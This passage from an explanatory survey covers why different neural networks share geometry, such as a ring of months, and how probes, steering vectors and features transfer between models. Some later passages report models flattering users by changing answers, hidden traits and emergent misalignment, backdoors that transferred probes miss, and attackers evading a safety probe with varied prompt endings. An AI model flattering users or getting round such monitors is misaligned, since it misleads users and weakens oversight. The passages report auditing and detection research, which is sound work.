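*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the proof first appeared, describes an experiment with two six-layer networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits. The pictures were scrambled by a different random transformation for each network. Every hidden layer of one network still became aligned with every hidden layer of the other. This also happened in networks with a simple nonlinearity, which the proof doesn't cover.

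Ziyin and Chuang conclude that none of the three pressures proposed by Huh and colleagues (more tasks, more capacity, a bias towards simplicity) plays a part in this model. All the competing solutions compute the same function, so they are equally capable and equally simple. The shared geometry still depends on the data, through how the inputs vary and what the network has to output. Transforming the inputs leaves it unchanged, but transforming the targets changes it, a prediction that they had not yet tested.

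Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) object in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the model is too simple to explain agreement between practical networks. If all layers hold the same representation up to rotation and size, the whole network amounts to a single layer. The layers of a language model differ a great deal. In Gemma, for example, the months' figure around "May" improved from layer to layer. The proof is better evidence that the training procedure can produce agreement than that it does so in language models.

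### What the model is trained to do

The learner's **objective**, the quantity that training tries to improve, can also shape the geometry. Bangachev and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ciernik and colleagues, *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, for the finding that models with similar objectives have more similar representations. Their own comparison of 435 pairs of representations, from language, image and mixed models, also supports this. Pairs in which both models had been trained on text agreed more, after allowing for size, depth, width and amount of training data. But these properties tend to go together, so the comparison can't cleanly separate their effects.

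Shi and colleagues isolated the effect of the objective by comparing two contrastive learners in an idealised world like the one Huh and colleagues used, where certain items tend to occur together. One learner uses the InfoNCE loss, and its inner products come to match pointwise mutual information (PMI), apart from a constant and a change of scale. The other uses the spectral contrastive loss, and its inner products match the ratio whose logarithm is PMI.

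Both learn from the same statistic, but they turn it into different distances. If the squared distance between two items is D for the InfoNCE learner, then after scaling all vectors to length 1 it is

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

for the spectral learner, where t is a constant that sets how strongly similar items attract each other. Suppose that InfoNCE places the months very nearly on a circle of radius 1, and that t is 0.5:

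| Months apart | Distance with InfoNCE | Distance with the spectral loss |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| **3** | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| **6** | 2.00 | 1.40 |

For the spectral learner, October is barely farther from April than July is. But the order of the distances is the same in both columns, so the nearest neighbours are the same too. The spectral distances still depend only on the gap between months, so the change of objective preserves translation symmetry, and the first two principal components show the same circle. The spectral learner has stronger ripples in the remaining dimensions, which lowers the CKA of the two geometries to 0.91.

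In simulations of this world, the two learners agreed on the order of distances only after a great deal of data. None of 96 pairs of runs put the distances among eight test items in exactly the same order after 268 million examples, but 94 pairs did after 17 billion. The distances themselves still differed after a trillion examples, by the amount the theorem predicts.

When image networks were trained with the two losses on 500,000 pictures, all 64 pairs disagreed even about nearest neighbours. Fitting a single rising curve to the distances removed only 15 per cent of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, whereas under the theorem's idealised assumptions the right curve would remove all of it. Runs with the same objective agreed more than Shi and colleagues predicted, and runs with different objectives agreed less.

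Comparing GPT-2, Llama and Gemma can't show how the objective affects the geometry, because all three learned to predict the next token. The word vectors from Wikipedia are more useful because they were trained with a different objective, and the months still form a ring in them.

### How much text the model has seen

If the text supplies the target, each model has to estimate that target from a limited sample, and models should agree best where the sample is largest. Bangachev and colleagues tested this prediction. They describe a representation as a sum of **signal**, **bias** and **noise**:

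f(X) = A (Z ⊙ M) + η

For the word "July", Z is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes apply, such as being a month or belonging to summer. M gives each attribute a weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A turns the result into a point in space by assigning a direction to each attribute. Z is the signal, which is supposed to be the same for every model. A and M are the bias, which depends on the architecture and training. The noise η is the error from training on too little data.

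To measure the effect of noise, they ran common English words through language models and text-embedding models. They sorted the words by frequency into groups of 500 and measured how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. The overlap was highest for the most frequent words and fell roughly linearly with 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. The pattern persisted when they kept only words that were a single token in every model, and when they kept only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives.

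Sampling error is usually proportional to one over the square root of the amount of text. In the invented counts used earlier, "December" and "ski" occurred together 12 times. Another text of the same length from the same source might easily have a count of 9 or 15, a difference of about a quarter either way. With a hundred times as much text, the count would be around 1,200 and would typically vary by about 35, or 3 per cent, so the error in the estimated association would be a tenth of what it was.

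This supports the data-based account because all the words in a comparison pass through the same two networks. If architecture and training alone produced the agreement, there would be no obvious reason for it to depend on how often people write a word. The dependence on frequency also fits the case of the months, whose names are common words.

The evidence is indirect. Nobody changed a word's frequency and retrained the models, and the frequencies come from a general word list, not from the models' own training text. Two models trained on the same web pages would also share much of their sampling error, so they would make many of the same mistakes. Some of the disagreement about rare words may instead arise because training barely moves their vectors from their random starting values. This explanation also depends on rare words having too little data, but the noise would come from the training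 run, not from the sample of text.

Work by Doshi and colleagues on artificial languages suggests another reason why more data makes models more alike. Their languages share only the abstract upper rules of a grammar, and transformers learn the rules from the bottom up. A model trained on few sentences learns the rules peculiar to its language but never reaches the shared ones. Here extra data reduces noise and also lets the model learn the structure that the languages have in common.

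Bangachev and colleagues also removed some of the bias by subtracting each model's average representation and scaling the results to length 1. This raised the neighbour overlap for every pair of models. To see how an average can hide agreement, suppose a model adds (10, 0) to every season in the square, which moves winter from (1, 0) to (11, 0) and summer from (−1, 0) to (9, 0). Scaled to length 1, these opposite seasons both become (1, 0). Subtracting the average first restores the square. Some apparent disagreement between models therefore comes from an offset that all inputs share, which carries no information about how the model relates one word to another.

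Bangachev and colleagues are sceptical of PMI as the common target. They point out that different data sets may have different PMI tables, and that a table covering billions of items would have to be very regular to fit into a few thousand dimensions. Many contrastive models also adjust the constant t during training, which changes the best solution. These are good objections to the claim that whole representations converge on one PMI table, but they are weaker against the explanation of the month circle, which requires only the table's strongest seasonal patterns to be preserved.

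### The thesis that survives

Text statistics determine which patterns are available and how strong they are, and a model that can learn those patterns will arrange the items accordingly. This claim holds up better than the claim that the statistics determine the exact distances between items, which is too strong. Two models can learn from the same statistic and arrive at different distances because they started from different weights or had different objectives.

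For the months, the text accounts for the ring and its calendar order. The learner partly determines whether the ring is round or stretched and how large its ripples are. For numbers, the frequencies in the text are enough to produce spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every network that Fu and colleagues trained on it. Numbers become separable by last digit only if their contexts carry that information and the network can use it, which the plain LSTM could not.

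Large language models may agree more closely than their training data alone would make them, because their developers have settled on similar designs. Nearly all the models use residual connections and next-token prediction. A close match between Llama and Gemma in exact distances would therefore be weaker evidence for the influence of text than the looser match between Gemma and a table of word counts, because Gemma has much less in common with the table than with Llama.

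The controlled comparisons behind this conclusion used numbers, images and idealised data. Fu and colleagues leave open whether months and weekdays also have some structure that every learner acquires and some that only certain learners do. A direct test would be to train an LSTM and a transformer on the same text and compare how they represent months.

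## Moving probes, features and steering vectors between models

The finding that months form a ring can hold in a new model even if all the distances have changed, because a stretched ring is still a ring. Transferring other interpretability results requires the models to be more alike. A researcher may want to fit a probe on Llama and use it on Gemma, or do the same with a **steering vector**, a direction added to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Copying the numbers across doesn't work, because each model's coordinates point in arbitrary directions and the two models may have different numbers of coordinates.

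### What the target model has to share

Call the model that a result comes from the source and the new model the target. Different results need different grades of sameness:

| Result from the source | What the target must share |
|---|---|
| **"The months form a ring"** | The order of the months around some plane of the space |
| **A distance or an angle** | The Gram matrix, up to overall size |
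| **A linear probe** | A linear relation to the source, which the researcher has to find |
| **A sparse-autoencoder feature** | The same linear relation, and a concept that both models represent |
| **A steering vector** | The same linear relation, and later layers that respond to the push in the same way |

Checking for a ring only requires plotting the months in the target model. Moving a probe or steering vector from the source model to the target requires a map between their spaces, and the map changes probes and steering vectors differently. Suppose the source has the months on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1), and the target has them on the same circle stretched to five times its length in the January–July direction. The map from source to target multiplies the first coordinate by 5. A steering vector is a step from one point to another, so the map applies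 to it directly. The step from January to April is (−1, 1) in the source and (−5, 1) in the target.

A probe turns a position into a score. In the source, the weights (1, 1) give positive scores to the months from December to May and negative scores to the rest. On the target's stretched ring, any probe's first weight has to be divided by 5 to give the same scores, so these weights become (1/5, 1). Treating the probe like a steering vector would change them to (5, 1), which gives May and November scores with the wrong sign.

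If M maps the source model's representations to the target's and N maps the target's back to the source's, a steering vector v becomes Mv and a probe w becomes Nᵀw. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses both rules to move sparse-autoencoder features, because each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the representation. If the map is a rotation, the two rules give the same result.

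### Fitting a map from shared inputs

The usual method has five steps:

1. Choose some **anchors**, texts that both models can process. They need no labels.
2. Run both models on every anchor, record one layer's representations in each, and subtract each model's average.
3. Fit a map that takes the source's representations as close as possible to the target's.
4. Carry the probe or steering vector through the map.
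5. Test it in the target on new inputs, next to a probe or vector made in the target itself.

Let X and Y be the two matrices of centred representations, with one row per anchor. **Orthogonal Procrustes** finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖². The solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. In this decomposition, U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ is diagonal. The main alternative, linear regression, can also stretch and shear the space.

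A map can carry over only the directions in which its anchors vary. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) used 600 anchor sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set. After centring, 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions, while the models had between 2,560 and 4,096. The map loses anything outside those 599 dimensions, and Alpman and Altun estimate that this lowered the agreement between carried and native probe directions by 10 to 30 per cent. The choice of anchors also matters. When Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages, the score of one carried probe for malicious instructions rose from 0.78 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance.

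The new inputs in the last step have to be really new. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which finds that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, sets a good example. It fits the rotation on some words and tests steering on others that share no stem with them, so a rotation fitted on "skiing" is never tested on "ski".

### Twenty-four ways to match two rings

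Anchors pair each point in one model with a point in the other. Without such pairs, a researcher has to match the points by shape alone, and a perfectly symmetric ring of months can be matched in more than one way. Turning the ring by any multiple of 30 degrees puts every month on a month, which gives 12 matches, and combining each turn with a reflection gives 12 more. All 24 preserve every distance, so the symmetry that explains why models share the ring also makes it impossible to tell from the shape which point is January. If the researcher picked the match that is half a turn off, a probe for January would respond to July.

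One known month cuts the 24 possible matches to two. With January fixed, the ring can still flip over and exchange February with December, March with November, and so on. Fixing July as well leaves both matches possible, because July lies on the same mirror line, but fixing any other month leaves only one. Words from outside the calendar can also help identify the correct match. "Snow" and "beach" would separate winter from summer, but separating spring from autumn would take a word like "harvest". Irregularities such as the second meaning of "May" could also identify the correct match, if both models have them.

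A whole space of text representations has far more irregularities than a ring. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used these irregularities to translate between text-embedding models without any paired embeddings. They trained a translator on embeddings of a million passages from each of two models, with no passage in common. The training had three main aims: a second network should be unable to tell the translator's output from the target model's real embeddings, translating there and back should return the original embedding, and the inner products between passages' embeddings should stay the same.

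To test it, they translated the embedding of a new text and checked whether the nearest of several thousand candidates in the target was the same text. These are the results for pairs of models built on different pretrained networks:

| Test texts | Candidates | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training** | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| **Tweets** | 800 | 53–100% |
| **Medical records** | 8,192 | 1–60% |
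| **Questions and answers, with CLIP as one of the models** | 8,192 | 0–72% |

A standard method matched almost none of the question-and-answer texts correctly, even though it had the list of candidates. When Jha and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve inner products, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to zero, so the shared Gram matrix was essential. Pairs drawn from three of the models are less informative, because all three descend from the same pretrained network, BERT, and their embeddings matched at 99 per cent or better without translation.

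The method is also fragile. Jha and colleagues had to train each translator from several random starts and keep the best. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 81 per cent with 50,000 passages from the source to 1 per cent with 10,000. Both models' passages came from the same collection, which made their overall distributions alike.

Dhimoila and colleagues failed to align the sparse features of three vision models without paired examples. On a scale where 1 is best, translation scored 0.14 and matching individual concepts scored 0. When one example in a hundred was paired, the scores rose to 0.73 and 0.80, at least as high as when every example was paired. Pairs are easy to get when a researcher can run both models on the same text, so unpaired methods matter mainly when someone has a model's embeddings but not the model.

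### Probes that cross families

Alpman and Altun made the broadest test of probes. They used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which give 30 ordered pairs, and took representations at 60 per cent of each model's depth. Their measure was the **AUROC**, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The share kept compares how far the carried and the native probe each rise above 0.5:

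| Task | Native AUROC | Carried AUROC | Share kept, first 12 pairs | Share kept, 18 pairs with Llama or OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **hh-rlhf (conversations)** | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| **XSTest (unsafe requests)** | 0.98 | 0.97 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| **MATH-500 (mathematics problems)** | 0.79 | 0.78 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| **TruthfulQA (true statements)** | 0.87 | 0.82 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The AUROC columns cover the first 12 pairs, which use only Qwen and Gemma models. In four of those pairs, both models come from the same family. In all 18 later pairs, the models come from different families, and the probes lost little more performance than in the first 12.

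Each of these probes is the average representation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. Logistic regression, which also accounts for how the examples scatter, did worse on XSTest (0.91) and MATH-500 (0.70) after being moved between models. It gives extra weight to directions in which representations vary little, and Alpman and Altun found that those directions match less well across models than directions of large variation.

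A rotation transferred probes better than more flexible maps did at every number of anchors, even though the flexible maps fitted the anchors better. The flexible maps were ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and small neural networks. With 20,000 anchors, they explained 58 to 66 per cent of the variance on held-out anchors, compared with 41 per cent for a rotation with the best overall scale. With 600 anchors, probes transferred by the rotation had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the flexible maps.

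An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the anchors have a variance of 100 in topic and 1 in season, and the two models match perfectly on both. Ridge regression with a penalty of 10 keeps 100/(100 + 10), or 91 per cent, of the topic direction but only 1/(1 + 10), or 9 per cent, of the season direction. The fit is still excellent because the anchors barely vary in season. But a probe that weighted topic and season equally would end up 39 degrees from the correct direction, while a rotation would map it correctly. In the real models, ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter of the anchors' directions about seven times as much as the strongest quarter. About 40 per cent of the MATH-500 probe, by squared length, lay outside the strongest quarter of directions.

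A probe can still work after being moved to another model even if the two models' geometries match poorly. The rotation left more than half of the variance in the anchors unexplained. On MATH-500, the moved probe and the native one were about 82 degrees apart but performed almost equally well. In thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups of texts, so a probe that works after the move is weak evidence that the models have the same geometry.

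A harder test is to make the target model produce whole answers from the source model's representations. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) tried this between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, using a linear map fitted on 4,000 exam questions. It worked only in the very last layers, and the change from failure to success with depth was almost a single step. The test may favour these layers because it reads the answers through the target's output layer. However, Roeder and colleagues' theorem also predicts a linear relation there between models with equal predictions.

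Within a model family, the middle layers transfer better. Chen and colleagues used an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) to feed a small model's middle representations into the rest of a larger model. The larger model's loss rose by 11 per cent for GPT-2, 27 per cent for Pythia and 39 per cent for Gemma 2. Štefánik and colleagues found that a probe for numbers can even move between the middle layers of a single model without a map.

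### Steering vectors lose more on the way

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between the same three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to move probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between all six ordered pairs of models, which gives 12 comparisons. They set each vector's strength so that it changed the target model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount. This prevented a vector from scoring higher just because it was applied more strongly.

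Probes carried between models kept 81 to 91 per cent of the native probes' above-chance performance. Carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the native vectors' effect, and did worse than the carried probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a question, carried probes kept 89 to 96 per cent and carried steering vectors kept 30 to 79 per cent.

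This is only a tendency, since nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The native probes were also close to perfect, which compresses the differences between probes. On a scale without that ceiling, carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and beat the steering vectors in nine comparisons. Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral texts. In preliminary tests, Alpman and Altun also tried writing carried representations and weights back into the target model. They restricted their study to reading because these attempts failed criteria they had set beforehand.

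Sadeghi and Becker found that a good probe can be a poor steering vector even within one model, before any transfer between models. Steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the difference between the averages for true and false statements.

Steering vectors have transferred more easily between models of different sizes in the same family. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens, then applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final representation with that token's output vector. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model on behaviours such as refusal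 and flattery, in most cases much as its own vectors did. Transferred vectors also reduced toxic output across GPT-2 models of different sizes.

Output vectors can serve as anchors for the middle layers because each layer of a transformer adds to a running total. Part of a push towards a word's output vector in the middle of the network therefore remains at the end, where it makes that word more likely. The method needs the models to share a set of tokens and the geometry of their output vectors, but models in the same family may not share that geometry. Lee and colleagues compared the pairwise similarities of 20,000 tokens and found high correlations among the GPT-2 models and among the Llama 3 models' output vectors, but low correlations within Gemma 2.

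Chen and colleagues nevertheless moved steering vectors between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models of Gemma 2, using a map fitted on middle-to-late representations instead. The vectors made the model answer in another language. They worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for languages with more text. Bangachev and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of words depend on frequency in a similar way. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

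Several groups have also moved steering vectors between model families. Huang, Huang and colleagues used a linear transformation in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, and Sadeghi and Becker credit Oozeer and colleagues (2025) with using affine maps and autoencoders. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports moving vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour from Llama 3.1 8B to a Qwen model through a shared dictionary of features. These results show that a transferred vector can work, but they are less informative about how much effectiveness is lost in the transfer. Measuring that requires comparing the transferred vector with the target model's own vector when both cause the same level of side effects.

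### Features and shared dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation to train, so it would be useful to transfer its whole dictionary of features from one model to another. When Chen and colleagues transferred one from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 21 to 42 per cent, partly because the transferred dictionary can describe at most as many dimensions as the smaller model has. It is still a good starting point for further training. On Pythia, it saved 30 to 50 per cent of the computation needed to reach a high standard.

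Chen and colleagues found that structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently in GPT-2. Semantic features, such as one for food, tended to transfer either well or badly, perhaps because the larger model uses its extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

A different approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. A **crosscoder** adds together what it computes from each model to get a single list of active features. In the **universal sparse autoencoder** of Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), each model has its own encoder, and training requires the features computed from one model to reconstruct the others' representations too. Dhimoila and colleagues compared both with their own version, which also requires the same feature to be active in every model:

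| Method | Translation | Matching concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Crosscoder, all models together** | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| **Crosscoder, one model at a time** | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| **Universal sparse autoencoder** | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| **Dhimoila and colleagues' version** | 0.73 | 0.80 |

These scores are for image models. The universal autoencoder translates well, but an entry in its dictionary often stands for different things in different models, so a researcher can't simply copy the labels from one model to another. The crosscoder loses its good score for matching concepts when it has only one model's representations to work with.

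Features may be more alike across models than the representations they come from. Bangachev and colleagues compared image and text models using the lists of active features that separate sparse autoencoders produced. These lists usually agreed better across models than the original representations did.

### Traits that common text does not fix

This evidence is strongest for properties of the input, such as whether a request is unsafe or a review is positive. The models' training text covers such properties in much the same way. Developers then fine-tune each model on their own data, and the shared text does not determine what fine-tuning adds.

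Alpman and Altun moved flattery probes between models and tested whether they predicted when the target would change its answer to suit the user. Logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62 after the move, and averages-based probes from 0.78 to 0.71. Much of the loss arose because the models flatter on different prompts, and their labels agreed only weakly (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). This disagreement accounted for 98 per cent of the averages-based probes' loss on prompts that the models shared and in which the user pushed for a different answer. On the full set of prompts it accounted for 31 per cent, and the rest came from a worse direction. No map between the models could fix the label disagreement, because even a perfect copy of the source's probe would predict when the source flatters rather than when the target does.

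Geometry can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Lee and colleagues found a correlation close to 1 between the token geometry of each Llama 3 base model and that of its instruction-tuned version, although the two respond to users very differently. Matching geometry on ordinary words is therefore weak evidence about what fine-tuning has changed.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that hidden traits passed from one model to another through training data only when the two models shared a starting point. Such a trait depends on the particular weights, so there is no reason to expect it to lie in a matching place in another model family. The month ring, by contrast, appears in models that share no weights.

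Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can also make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets out a strict test for transferring a direction for this behaviour between model families. Subtracting the transferred direction must reduce the misbehaviour without making the output incoherent. Subtracting a random direction, a perpendicular one, or one from the wrong layer or the wrong source must achieve less than half that reduction. Without controls like these, a transferred direction could appear to work merely because changing the activations in any direction disrupts the behaviour.

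### Auditing a new or closed model

An auditor can't fit any of the maps to a closed model that returns only text, because fitting one requires the model's internal representations. The auditor can infer from open models that a closed model trained on ordinary text very probably has a ring of months, but nobody outside the company can locate or use it.

Embeddings are an exception, because companies often store and share them. Jha and colleagues used their unpaired translator to recover some information from as many as 80 per cent of a sample of 50 company emails, using only the emails' embeddings and without access to the model that made them. The result matters for privacy as well as geometry, because a leaked table of embeddings can reveal information about the texts behind it.

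When a new model's weights are open, an auditor can start on the first day with a probe carried over from another model. However, training an equally good probe in the new model may take few labelled examples. Alpman and Altun calculated that one would need four or fewer for unsafe requests, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for true statements and 57 for mathematics problems. They recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available, and carrying a probe over when the texts are private or gone. Averaging probes from several other model families closed 38 to 46 per cent of the remaining gap on three of the four tasks.

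The transferred probe's alarm threshold did not hold for a different kind of harmless prompt. Alpman and Altun set it to give 5 per cent false alarms on one kind, but it gave 31 per cent on the safe requests in XSTest. A native probe was nearly as bad, at 27 per cent. After they reset the threshold on safe requests of the right kind, the transferred probe caught 81 per cent of the unsafe requests and the native probe 86 per cent. Attackers are a bigger problem. When an adversary could try 20 different endings for a malicious prompt, the transferred probe caught only half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a native probe.

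If a transferred probe detects nothing, an auditor learns little. The concept may lie in a direction that the anchors don't cover, and a map fitted on ordinary text would not capture a backdoor that such text doesn't trigger. The target may also represent something that the source doesn't, which no probe from the source could detect. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* addresses this last gap by training a joint dictionary on two models to find the features on which they differ.

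## When models share a geometry but compute differently

A probe that still works when moved to another model shows that both models hold the same information, but not that they use it in the same way. Suppose two models place the months on identical circles, and both are asked for the month three months after November. The first could rotate November's position by 90 degrees. The second could convert November to 11, add 3 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Their Gram matrices for the months would match perfectly and both would answer correctly, even though they computed the answer differently.

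Researchers have to interfere with such models to tell them apart. One common method is **patching**, which copies part of a model's internal state from its run on one prompt into its run on another. If the copied part holds the number 14, the new answer should change predictably.

### The clock and the pizza

The classic example comes from tiny networks that learn only modular addition, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One had standard attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. The other had fixed attention that always gave both numbers equal weight. Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks used the circles differently.

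The two methods are easier to follow with 12 numbers than with 59. The **clock algorithm** adds 1 and 3 like this:

1. Place 1 at 30 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees.
2. Add the angles to get 120 degrees.
3. Read off the number at 120 degrees, which is 4.

A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so the second step, adding 30° and 90°, requires multiplication. The horizontal coordinate of the answer is cos 30° × cos 90° − sin 30° × sin 90° = −0.5, which is cos 120°.

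The **pizza algorithm** starts from the same circle:

1. Place 1 at 30 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 60 degrees.
3. Find the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies. Each line belongs to one answer, and this one belongs to 4.

Every pair of numbers that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on that line:

| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
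|---|---|---|---|
| **2 + 2** | 60°, 60° | 60° | 1 |
| **1 + 3** | 30°, 90° | 60° | 0.87 |
| **0 + 4** | 0°, 120° | 60° | 0.5 |
| **7 + 9** | 210°, 270° | 240° | 0.87 |

The method must treat the two ends of the line as the same answer. This requires only an absolute value, which simple networks can compute easily. The method is weak on opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

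This weakness helps distinguish the two kinds of network. A pizza network should give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while a clock network's score should not depend on the distance. In the network with fixed attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance. Its accuracy rose from 32.8 per cent with only one of its circles left in place to 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The standard network's scores depended much less on the distance, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy with three circles.

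Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they re-examined the published networks and trained hundreds more. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same wave and plotted each group's inputs. In both kinds of network, the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas the clock algorithm would put them on a ring. The supposed clock network also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

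According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), clock and pizza networks use the same abstract algorithm and differ only in low-level details. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth one, and the groups together single out one number.

The example is therefore weaker evidence that trained networks compute differently than it once seemed. It still shows that networks whose embeddings form a circle can add in more than one way, and both sides needed evidence from outside the embeddings to argue their case.

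### Llama counts months in tens

The month circle is a clearer case. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February, instead of making the expected half-turn around the circle.

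Feucht and colleagues first located the addition by searching for small subspaces of the model's internal state that they could swap between prompts. Before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping the subspace for the starting month changed the answer as expected more than 95 per cent of the time. Immediately after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could find a subspace for the answer instead.

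They then patched between months and plain arithmetic. When they copied the relevant state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model gave one of the two predicted numbers, 14 or sometimes 114, in over 60 per cent of cases and never named a month.

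The second experiment distinguishes counting from rotation. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 are the same point, September. Llama's state at layer 18 distinguished them, since questions with these two sums led to different numbers after patching. Even when the model got a question wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching often showed that it had computed the right sum, 30. Most of its errors on shorter intervals came when the answer passed the end of the year. That fits a model that adds correctly and then makes mistakes converting the sum to a month. If the model rotated a circle instead, passing December should be no harder than passing June.

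The model encodes the sum in waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, like the number representations described earlier. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these waves on ordinary addition, then used them to change the sum in questions about months. Changing it from 7 to 6 should turn July into June, and such changes shifted the answers as predicted, though the researchers had to amplify the waves tenfold. They also traced the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. Disabling these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the others in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent.

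The month circle is present throughout the layers at the word for the starting month. At the end of the prompt, where the addition takes place, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues had already shown that moving a month around the circle in the early layers changes the answer. Together, these results suggest that the circle helps to identify the starting month and reappears for the answer, but that the model doesn't do the addition on the circle.

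The later circle also affects the model's answer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* found that moving the same model's state at layer 28 along the curve through the days or months shifted the answer through the neighbouring ones in order. When the state was moved in a straight line between two points instead, the answer jumped, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day or month. These results are consistent with the model adding in base ten, because layer 28 comes after it has converted the sum.

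Other tasks may use even less of the available geometry. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that compared two numbers and encoded each one along a separate direction. The model's state had 3,584 dimensions, but moving it within the plane of those two directions was enough to change the answer predictably.

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and they didn't work out how it converts 14 to February. Mistral and Gemma both have the circle, but we don't know whether they add months in the same way.

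### Sixteen models on 800 problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether models that represent problems alike also reason alike. They used 16 models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 from each of four collections covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the models' representations at the last token of each prompt. Most of the results concern the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

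They first found that the models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) was 0.897 for problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 for those that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.645 and 0.584. The two largest models didn't change this pattern, and it also appeared in four models without instruction tuning.

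Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems a model's attention spreads more evenly over the prompt, which blurs the differences between models. In the six models they checked, attention tended to be more spread out on problems that fewer models solved (correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value), but they didn't test whether this causes the agreement between models.

The pattern varies a great deal by subject:

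| Problems | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| **Science** | 0.110 |
| **Misconceptions** | 0.084 |
| **Common sense** | 0.007 |
| **Mathematics** | −0.122 |

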